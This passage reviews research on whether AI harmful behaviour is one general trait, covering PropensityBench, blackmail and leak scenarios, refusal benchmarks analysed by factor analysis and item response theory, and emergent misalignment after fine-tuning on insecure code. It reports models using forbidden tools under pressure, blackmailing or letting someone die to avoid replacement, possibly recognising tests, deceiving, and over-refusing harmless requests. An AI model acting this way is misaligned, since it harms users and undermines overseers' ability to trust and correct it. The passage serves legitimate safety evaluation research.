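A model that can't leave a task unfinished, and so breaks rules whenever the permitted route fails, is dangerous in many jobs. But this trait is narrower than harmfulness, and it may not predict how the model behaves when nothing has gone wrong or when a user asks for something harmful. In simulations with 14 recent models, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguishes "harmful compliance", where a model carries out a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", where a model acts on its own motives against the user's instructions. PropensityBench tests whether models break instructions, so its results can't show whether models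 prone to one of these kinds of misbehavior are also prone to the other.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described a way to separate traits from methods by measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing the correlations. An evaluator might measure how often a model misbehaves in cybersecurity, fraud and biosecurity, using a forbidden-tool test, ordinary office tasks that involve no threats, and logs of real use for each domain. This would give nine rates per model.

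If models have a general tendency to do harm, their results should correlate even when both the domain and the method differ, so that fraud in the office tasks predicts break-ins in the logs. If the correlations come only from the method, they should be high within the forbidden-tool test and disappear between methods. If models have a separate tendency in each domain, two methods should agree more about the same domain than about different ones.

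PropensityBench allows a small version of this comparison because it ran every test twice, with different names for the forbidden tool. One name made the danger obvious, such as "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access", and the other sounded harmless, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing and the instructions gave the same warning, but the average failure rate rose from 46.9% with the obvious names to 64.2% with the harmless ones. Except for the 64.2% figure, the results so far in this section use the obvious names. The next table gives average correlations across the 12 models, again calculated from the published domain rates.

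| | Same domain | Different domains |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of name | – | 0.93 |
| Different kind of name | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Changing the tool's name changes the models' ranking about as much as changing the domain does. This is a problem for reading the domain rates as measures of four separate tendencies, because a label should matter less than the difference between a virus and a server. The domain does seem to have some effect, since 0.91 is higher than 0.87, but with 12 models the difference is too small to rely on. The 0.87 also suggests that much of what the domains share does not depend on the tool's name.

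A new name is a very small change of method, however. Removing the pressure is a bigger change, and it reorders the models much more. The models' totals with and without pressure correlate at only 0.68. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest rate of the 12 without pressure, at 3.7%, and the second-highest with it, at 77.8%. Some of this may be because many rates without pressure were near zero, which left little room for models to differ. But both sets of runs used the same scenarios and tools, so a test that another group designed from scratch could well agree even less with these results.

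*Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses seven tasks to measure instrumental behaviours, which are steps that would help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources. It starts from ordinary working conditions and adds pressure in a controlled way, and it classes PropensityBench as a high-stakes test with simulated dangerous tools. Running a few dozen models through both designs, in matching domains, would show much more about whether misbehaviour reflects a general trait than adding a fifth domain to either one.

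### Newer models and other kinds of misbehaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) ran a reduced version of PropensityBench and eight other tests on newer models between June and August 2026. It mainly tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, and found that they mostly can't. Its measurements also show how the same models behave in very different situations.

Two of the other tests are especially useful here. In one, the model is an airline's booking agent with a long list of rules, and a customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid. The booking system doesn't enforce the rules, so the model can break them. The other test uses stories in which the model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, often to protect its own goals or avoid replacement. The table shows which models misbehaved at least once in the situations the researchers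 reserved for their final analysis.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool | Broke the airline's rules | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning | never | yes | never |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning | never | yes | never |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | yes | yes | never |
| GPT-5.4 nano | yes | yes | never |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, low reasoning | yes | never | yes |
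| Six other entries | yes | yes | yes |

("Reasoning" means that the model works through the problem in writing before it acts.)

GPT-5.5 appears safer than DeepSeek V4 Pro with low reasoning on PropensityBench and the blackmail stories, but less safe on the airline test. A single general trait would produce this reversal only by chance. That is a real possibility, because the airline results cover only seven tasks with eight attempts at each, and a model that breaks the rules in 3% of attempts would get through all 56 without a violation about one time in five.

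On the other hand, six of the 12 entries misbehaved in all three tests, and the models that never used the forbidden tool also never blackmailed anyone, leaked secrets or let someone die. This is some evidence of a tendency that goes beyond PropensityBench's own design. The evidence is weakened by the possibility that these models behaved well because they recognised both PropensityBench and the blackmail stories as tests. Blandfort and Pawar could not check whether models did this, and warn that it might explain the newest models' zeros. PropensityBench and the blackmail stories are both public and dramatic, which may make them easier to recognise as safety tests than a conversation with an awkward airline customer.

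If the best models all score zero in every domain, PropensityBench can no longer show whether their remaining faults are correlated across domains. A model that scores zero in a small number of runs could also still misbehave a few percent of the time, which would be alarming in biosecurity.

Two models with the same cybersecurity rate may be failing quite different tasks. In the same study, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's pattern of failures, meaning which tasks it failed most often, was not shared with the other models. On their PropensityBench tasks, this model-specific part was about 62% of the variation they could measure reliably, a figure they treat as an upper bound. A similar calculation for the four domain averages in the 2025 results, leaving aside each model's overall level, gives about 23%. The two figures come from different models and slightly different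 methods, but the lower figure for domain averages is consistent with averaging over many tasks smoothing out each model's peculiarities.

### Uneven profiles in HarmProfile

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) emphasise the differences between domains even more strongly. They collected over 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models and sorted them into 15 categories, such as fraud, weapons, harassment and copyright infringement. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how severe a model's harmful outputs are.

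Many of the models scored unevenly across domains. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping people get round the safeguards of other AI models but only 0.35 for copyright. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising language. Ma and colleagues conclude that aggregate safety scores hide such differences.

But an uneven profile may again reflect only that models in general score lower in some domains than in others. For example, every model might score low on copyright because copying a text is rarely as dangerous as running a scam.

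In Grok's case, though, the score's formula implies that its position relative to other models did change. Half of the score comes from an automated grader. The other half is a win rate, which is how often an AI judge finds the model's output more harmful than another model's output in the same category. The grader's half can account for at most 0.50 of Grok's 0.52 gap between the two categories, so its win rates must have differed. They probably differed by a lot, because the grader's half would account for 0.50 only if Grok got full marks in one category and zero in the other. But each win rate is based on only ten outputs, compared with those of three other models, so some of the difference may be luck.

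More importantly, Ma and colleagues do not measure how likely a model is to produce harmful output. A model that does so once in 10,000 conversations could still score near 1 if that output was detailed and dangerous. Skill probably affects the score too, since a better writer can produce a more convincing scam. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.45 and the one with 27 billion scored 0.66. But across the models with a public rating of general ability, the correlation between ability and harmfulness was only 0.35, which is not statistically significant.

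HarmProfile also shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. The automated grader and the AI judge were both meant to measure harmfulness, but their results correlated at only 0.41. PropensityBench used the same method in every domain, and the correlation between any two domains was at least 0.92 with the obvious tool names. The two studies are too different for an exact comparison, but we would expect this contrast if the method strongly affects the results.

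### Deception, sycophancy and model size

A general trait of harmfulness should also show up in behaviours that don't belong to any one hazard domain, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Few studies have directly measured how these behaviours correlate across released models, but studies that compare small and large versions of the same model provide indirect evidence. If one trait caused all of these behaviours, they should mostly get better or worse together as models grow.

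Models that misbehave in one hazard domain often don't misbehave in the others. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collected published trends and found that whether larger models do better or worse depends on the behaviour. Several studies found larger models more sycophantic, while others found them better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In one experiment with Llama 3 models monitored by a lie detector, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Opposite trends can occur in the same models. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%, while reliance on language shortcuts, where the model answers from the text without properly using the image, fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

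Canale also measured how much corrective training Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed to reach a fixed standard. By these estimates, a model ten times larger needs about the same amount of training to stop giving false answers, three times as much to stop expressing risky preferences, and perhaps eight times as much to stop being sycophantic, although the last figure is very uncertain. So even if these faults share a cause, corrective training will not fix them all at the same rate.

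Two behaviours could diverge as models grow and still be correlated among models of similar size. For example, a company that trains carefully against deception may also train carefully against sycophancy. Most of the trends Canale collected also come from two to five sizes within one family, and many concern older models. They are better evidence against a single trait behind all the behaviours than against a weaker tendency shared by several. Factor analyses of refusal tests compare many more models and can estimate how many such tendencies there are.

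## How many separate traits do safety tests measure?

In most safety tests, researchers ask a model for something harmful and check whether it refuses. They have run such tests on far more models than the 12 in PropensityBench, enough to estimate how many traits are needed to explain the results. Three studies from 2026 made this estimate and reached different conclusions about whether one trait is enough.

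### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few factors that could have produced the correlations between tests. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the test's results follow that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on a single factor. Their correlations should then be 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The factor's share of the variance is the average of the squared loadings, here about 57%. If the last correlation were −0.30 instead, one factor could not explain the results, because the two positive correlations would require all three loadings to have the same sign, which would make the third correlation positive too.

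An extra factor almost always improves the fit a little, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. Horn's parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the matching factor in random data of the same size. Other measures compare the correlations the factors predict with the observed ones. An RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) of 0 is a perfect fit, and a value below 0.06 usually counts as close. A CFI (comparative fit index) of 1 is perfect, and 0.95 is the usual minimum.

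### How item response theory works

Factor analysis needs a score for each model on each test. The percentage of safe answers is the obvious choice, but it treats easy and hard questions alike. Item response theory instead estimates a model's level on a trait from the pattern of its answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level on the trait, where 0 is about average and 1 is one standard deviation higher. The question's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model answers safely half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability of a safe answer rises around that level. The table shows three invented questions.

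| Model's level (θ) | Hard and sharp (b = 1, a = 2) | Hard and vague (b = 1, a = 0.5) | Easy and sharp (b = −1, a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | over 99% |

The hard, sharp question separates the three models well. The vague question is equally hard but barely separates them, and the easy question is useful only for models below the average. A question's statistical information about a model is a²P(1 − P), so for a model at level 1, the hard, sharp question gives 16 times as much information as the vague one.

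The formula assumes that one trait drives all the answers. Researchers can test this by giving each model a separate level for each supposed trait and checking whether these levels predict answers they held back better than a single level does.

### Eight benchmarks, at least two traits

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. For the factor analysis, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every question they kept. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight trait estimates, and then analysed the correlations between those estimates.

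A one-factor model explains 47% of the variance and fits badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. A two-factor model explains 69%, but its CFI of 0.88 is still too low for a good fit. A three-factor model explains 77% and has a CFI of 0.97. The next table shows which benchmarks define each factor.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (all harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful), in the opposite direction |
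| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs); Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health requests) |

Strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, while strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65.

The most important result for an overall score is that some tests of refusal strictness correlate negatively with each other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but both correlate at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

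A plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard can rank a model that refuses everything above one that can partly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The first model would score 100%, 100% and 0%, for an average of 67%. A model that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 70% of the harmless ones would average only 63%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that the average correlation among the three benchmarks rises from −0.18 to 0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed, so that refusing harmless requests counts in a model's favour. The combined score then measures strictness much better, but nobody should use it to choose a model, because a model that refuses everything would get the best possible score. An evaluator measuring a trait should therefore reverse the benchmark, but one building an index should leave it as it is, since a buyer wants a model that refuses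 harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

The number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. A different version of parallel analysis keeps only two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the individual answers instead of the eight estimates, going from one trait to two improved the predictions about twice as much as going from two to three, and two traits scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity. They consider only "at least two" firmly established, and describe the factors' names as summaries of which tests group together.

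The contextual harm factor may partly reflect a shared scoring method. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score answers by matching fixed strings of text, while the others use trained classifiers or language models as judges. A model that words its refusals unusually could do badly on both for that reason alone.

### Several dimensions inside HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues asked whether even a single benchmark measures only one trait. Their data came from HELM Safety, where 81 models had answered 398 usable HarmBench questions. Of these, 199 are direct requests for harmful help, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

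They held back a fifth of the answers, fitted item response models to the rest and predicted the missing ones. Their main measure of error was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual answer. Perfect predictions score 0, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693. The best model with one dimension scored 0.322. A model with separate dimensions for direct, contextual and copyright requests scored 0.258, and it had the lower error in all five random divisions of the data. The typical probability given to the actual answer rose from about 72% to 77%.

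All three dimensions are correlated, but copyright less strongly. The correlation between direct and contextual requests is 0.785, while copyright's correlations with them are 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues think copyright's are lower because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and much less on whether the model classifies the request as harmful.

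A version with seven dimensions, one for each of HarmBench's harm categories (such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical or biological harm), had a log-loss of 0.255, barely better than the version with three. Apart from copyright, most of these categories correlate with one another at 0.65 to 0.85. So a model's refusals in one hazard domain are a good guide to its refusals in another, but they don't replace testing it there, because at a correlation of 0.75, results in one domain account for only 56% of the variance in the other.

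Copyright is so different that it alone might have produced this result, so Stewart and colleagues removed it and compared a model with one dimension to a model with two, one for direct requests and one for contextual requests. The two-dimension model still predicted better, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293 for the one-dimension model.

This check is less convincing than the main result because it relies on the one-dimensional two-parameter model. On the full data, that model scored 0.470, far worse than the 0.330 scored by a simpler version in which every question has the same discrimination. According to the published fit statistics, the two-parameter model also fit its own training data less well. The simpler version is a special case of it, so the fitting procedure probably failed to find good parameter values. A milder failure of the same kind could explain a gap of 0.015. The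 main result doesn't have this problem, because three dimensions also beat one, by 0.263 to 0.330, when both use the simpler version.

Stewart and colleagues also compared models from different companies. If HarmBench measured one trait, two models with the same level of it should be equally likely to pass any given question, whoever built them. But when they matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on the single score, the two groups differed on 13 questions. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, the groups differed on only one.

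Using a single score can create such differences by itself. Suppose one company's models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's at refusing direct ones. Two models with equal totals will then differ on many individual questions, though neither is safer overall. Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate scores are calculated from the same questions they are used to check, so matching models on them could also hide real differences between the companies. When they matched the models by harm category instead, two cybercrime questions still showed a difference between the companies.

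### One dominant dimension in MultiJail

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts covering 18 categories of harm, from theft to self-harm, with each prompt in ten languages. They collected ten answers to every prompt in every language, about 1.9 million in all.

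Zhang and colleagues judged the number of dimensions by eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive factor accounts for. By a common rule of thumb, one dimension is enough if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. In MultiJail it was 7.37 times as large. They conclude that models refuse different harms "primarily through a shared mechanism". The factor analysis alone cannot establish a mechanism, but they also cite separate research on the inner workings of models.

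In a further check that accounted for each model's general level, answers to two prompts from the same harm category were hardly more alike than answers to prompts from different categories. The remaining correlations averaged 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, well below the 0.2 at which researchers usually start to worry. So the harm categories explain very little beyond a model's general level.

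On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. The ranking of categories by difficulty was also only moderately consistent across configurations (Kendall's W = 0.465), so two models can have different weakest categories even when one dimension dominates.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one dimension dominates, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether adding more dimensions improves the predictions. One dimension can dominate even if adding others improves the predictions. The correlations between HarmBench's three dimensions imply a first eigenvalue about 3.9 times the second, so HarmBench would count as having one dominant dimension by the rule of thumb Zhang and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because they applied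 the rule to individual answers, but it suggests the studies' results differ less than their conclusions do.

The eight-benchmark study would fail even this rough test. Its first factor explains 47% of the variance and its second explains 22%, a ratio of about two. The likely reason is the choice of tests, since an analysis can generally find more factors when the tests are more varied. MultiJail contains only prompts meant to be harmful, so it cannot reveal a trade-off with answering harmless ones. HarmBench adds copyright, and the eight benchmarks add harmless requests and factual questions.

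The number of traits found also depends on whether the analysis uses benchmark scores or individual questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' main method reduces each benchmark to one number, so it can't detect several traits inside HarmBench. Analysing individual questions can, but it may also produce too many factors when there are far more questions than models. When they applied one version of parallel analysis to their individual questions, it allowed for as many as 22 factors, which they consider inflated.

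All three studies also treat related models as independent. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from only 16 base models and five developers, with most models run at four levels of randomness. Two settings of the same model differed by an average of 0.04 on the trait scale, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar failure rates. The evidence about how models differ therefore comes from at most 16 models.

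Four of those 16 are versions of Grok, and their configurations gave unsafe answers to as many as 28% of the prompts. No configuration from another developer exceeded 12%. If one family does worse in nearly every category, one factor may dominate even when the other models' strengths and weaknesses are unrelated. The other two studies have broader samples, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models include 36 from Alibaba.

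Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

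Finally, many tests no longer separate the best models. Stewart and colleagues had four HELM Safety datasets that might measure refusal, but three were saturated, with models passing 92% to 94% of the questions, so only HarmBench was left to analyse. In the more recent benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a perfect score to two decimal places, while Mistral Large has 0.17.

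When the best models all get full marks on a test, its correlations with other tests depend on the weaker models. The test can look unrelated to the others because its scores hardly vary, or strongly related if the same few old models fail every test. In both cases, the number of factors found depends on the models and tests included, and may not apply to the next generation.

### Is the trait just capability?

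If a factor analysis of safety tests finds one dominant trait, that trait could be general capability, since a more capable model may be better at interpreting prompts and identifying which answers score well. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the 2024 paper *Safetywashing* by Ren and colleagues showed that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with general capability. Checking whether the trait is capability requires a separate measure of capability as well as the safety tests.

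Wang and colleagues used two knowledge tests to calculate such a measure for models released in 2024 and 2025. Its relation to safety depended on which safety test they used and even on how they scored it. In R-Judge, for instance, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests, but their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated with it at only 0.16.

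R-Judge's official score is also flawed because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

A lack of capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, tests agents on harmful tasks and gives a higher safety score the less of each task they complete. A model that tries and fails can therefore score as well as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but it was also among the least knowledgeable. The score doesn't show whether it often refused or often tried and failed.

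*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) found a similar problem in 26 small models. The benchmarks it studied score a safe answer 1, a harmful one 0 and an unclear one, including gibberish, 0.5. In a comparison of 16 of the models on HarmBench, a GPT-4o judge called 55% of the answers unclear. When the researchers varied whether unclear answers counted as safe, harmful or something in between, a model's best and worst ranks among the 16 differed by more than seven places on average. On a set of short, plainly harmful prompts, where only 6% of the answers were unclear, the average difference was less than one place.

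Capability doesn't always make models look safer. Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. So capability could raise the correlation between some safety tests and lower it between others.

Results across languages also suggest that capability is not the whole explanation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). After the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation was only −0.03, so a model is not noticeably safer in the languages it handles unusually well. This does not settle whether more capable models are safer overall, because subtracting each model's average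 removes the overall differences between models.

Of all the factors, capability explains refusal strictness least well. A more capable model should be better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, so capability alone would make the two kinds of test correlate positively, but they correlate negatively. Wang and colleagues also found that, across 19 models, AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of harmful requests after adjusting for knowledge. The plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but models do seem to have a tendency to comply with harmful requests that is separate from their knowledge.

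### Refusing a request and choosing to do harm

The main limit of these factor analyses is that they mostly concern how models respond to users' requests. HarmBench and MultiJail give the model a harmful prompt and score the text it writes back. AgentHarm lets the model act, but a user still asks for the harm. These benchmarks don't measure whether a model will choose, on its own, a harmful way to carry out a legitimate request, which PropensityBench tests.

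A model that strictly refuses harmful requests could easily still take harmful actions that nobody requested. It might refuse every question about breaking into computers because its developer trained it on thousands of such questions, and still take over an administrator's account when that is the quickest way to fetch a file. Strict refusal might not help at all there, because nobody has made a request that the model should refuse. The strong correlations between domains in PropensityBench and in HarmBench therefore can't be added together as evidence for one trait.

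Recognising harm doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it either. Wang and colleagues compared how well models identified unsafe behaviour in R-Judge with how well they avoided blackmail and leaks in the fictional scenarios. The correlation was 0.41 across 18 models and fell to 0.23 across 25.

Researchers would need a similar analysis of agent tests to find out how many traits lie behind harm that agents choose themselves. Wang and colleagues applied parallel analysis to three agent-safety benchmarks with results for the same 18 models and found no factors. They draw no conclusion about underlying traits because the sample is so small.

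### Traits with an ideal range

The standard item response model also assumes that more of a trait is always better. That makes sense for a skill, but a model can refuse too much as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built a version for such cases, in which each question has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here σ(x) is the same curve as before, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first curve lowers the probability when a model has too little of the trait, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the range. When the range is narrow, a correction makes the curves steeper so that the probability at either limit stays close to one half.

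One question in the paper offers a certain $10 or either of two gambles, and the best option on average is the gamble with a 50% chance of $30. The paper sets the question's limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a basic discrimination of 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose the best option. The chance falls to about 90% at 0, 54% at 1, and 17% at 2, where the model is too cautious. A reckless model at −4 also has a 17% chance.

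If the upper limit is infinite, the second curve disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. Harmful propensity needs only one limit because its ideal value is zero. Refusal strictness, however, seems to have an ideal range. HarmBench detects models below that range and OR-Bench-Hard detects models above it, which would explain why one trait moves their scores in opposite directions.

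Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on 12 models and four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They used prompts to push each model to seven levels of each propensity, and in most cases the estimates correlated with the prompted levels at 0.9 or higher. Exceptions included a Nemotron model, for which the correlation on introversion was only 0.12.

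They then checked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On six existing benchmarks, none designed around a propensity, adding information about propensities to that about capabilities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the forecasting program, and by almost nothing when it was not. Because the forecasts were of correct answers, these results don't show that the method can predict harm.

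Romero and colleagues' October 2026 battery extends this approach to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions set in contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question offers a choice between the action that best serves the stated goal, an action that expresses the bias being tested, and one that is wrong for another reason. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with an intended range of acceptable levels, and GPT-5.1 estimated the ranges without seeing the intended ones. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%.

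That agreement shows only that two language models read the same scoring guides similarly. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities, and they say that grouping the 28 propensities into five clusters does not indicate how they interact. A factor analysis of results from a large, varied set of models could show whether the propensities are separate. Linking any of them to a general readiness to do harm would also require measuring how the same models behave as agents.

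## Does training that causes harm in one domain spread it to others?

Correlations across released models show which harmful tendencies occur together, but not why. A model that commits fraud and breaks into servers may do both because of a single tendency, or because its developer neglected two separate parts of its safety training. Researchers can help tell these explanations apart by training one copy of a model to misbehave in a single domain and another copy on harmless examples. If only the first copy starts to misbehave in other domains, the kinds of misbehaviour must be connected inside the model.

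### The insecure code experiment

This research began with an experiment, first reported in February 2025, in which teaching GPT-4o to write insecure code made it harmful in other ways. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the later journal version. The researchers used fine-tuning, which means they continued training the finished model on a small set of new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

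The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also praised Nazi ideology, said AI should enslave humans and gave illegal advice to users who had asked about ordinary problems. On eight test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. They had, however, picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance.

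Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, another learned from the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes, and the third learned to comply with harmful requests. None of them became misaligned in a similar way. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model also learns the intent behind the examples, which seems malicious when an assistant gives insecure code to users without telling them.

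The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while those trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. This supports the earlier distinction between refusing harmful requests and not doing harm unprompted.

### Replications

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but not in every model. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about half the time in GPT-4.1, and other groups produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They trained each model twice on insecure code, with different random starting conditions, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned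 both times, while three did once and seven never did.

The comparison with educational code also failed to replicate in a smaller model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the ordinary version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational one.

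Incidental features of the training data can matter too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the same model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment and keep it from returning during the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

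Harm in one domain doesn't always spread. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill before any wider misalignment was detectable. Stopping training at that point would leave a model with a serious fault in one domain and apparently normal behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues tested a different model and doubted that early stopping would prevent wider misalignment, so the timing may vary between models.

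### Eight behaviours measured separately

Most of these studies report one overall rate of misaligned answers, which can't show which behaviours spread. EMERGE, a benchmark from November 2026, measures eight behaviours separately. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, producing 104 models. Six sets contain wrong advice about cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. The other seven contain insecure code, wrong mathematics, bad medical answers, bad political opinions, "evil" answers, invented facts and sycophancy. For 12 of the 13 sets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

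They then asked 3,202 questions, about 400 per behaviour, and had two AI models judge the answers. They measured how far training raised each rate of bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it. A rise from 0% to 50% and a rise from 60% to 80% both give a shift of 0.5.

A model trained on bad medical advice should give more of it, so that increase would not be evidence that harm spreads to other domains. Domingues and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into 15 subject areas, including "other" for questions with no clear subject. For each training set, they removed every question on a subject that appeared in even one training example. They also excluded hallucination for models trained on invented facts and sycophancy for models trained on sycophancy. They dropped a behaviour from a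 training set's results if fewer than 100 questions remained for it.

The table shows the average shifts. "Link to overall shift" is the rank correlation between a behaviour's shift and the average shift across behaviours. The last column gives the fewest questions that remained for any training set, excluding the behaviour that the set directly trained.

| Behaviour | Shift after bad examples | Shift after good examples | Link to overall shift | Fewest questions left |
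|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 24 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.90 | 400 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 402 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 167 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 16 |
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.65 | 207 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.59 | 1 |

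All eight behaviours got worse on average after training on bad examples, and hardly any did after training on good ones. Hallucination, abuse, discrimination and anti-human sentiment rose together most closely. Deception and help with weapons of mass destruction correlated least with the average change across all eight. Every correlation in the table is somewhat inflated because each behaviour is included in that average.

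Deception rose by about 21 percentage points on average, roughly the same as discrimination and abusive content. Its increase appears to be the largest mainly because of the formula, since the original models already deceived in 40% to 70% of their answers and there was little room for an increase.

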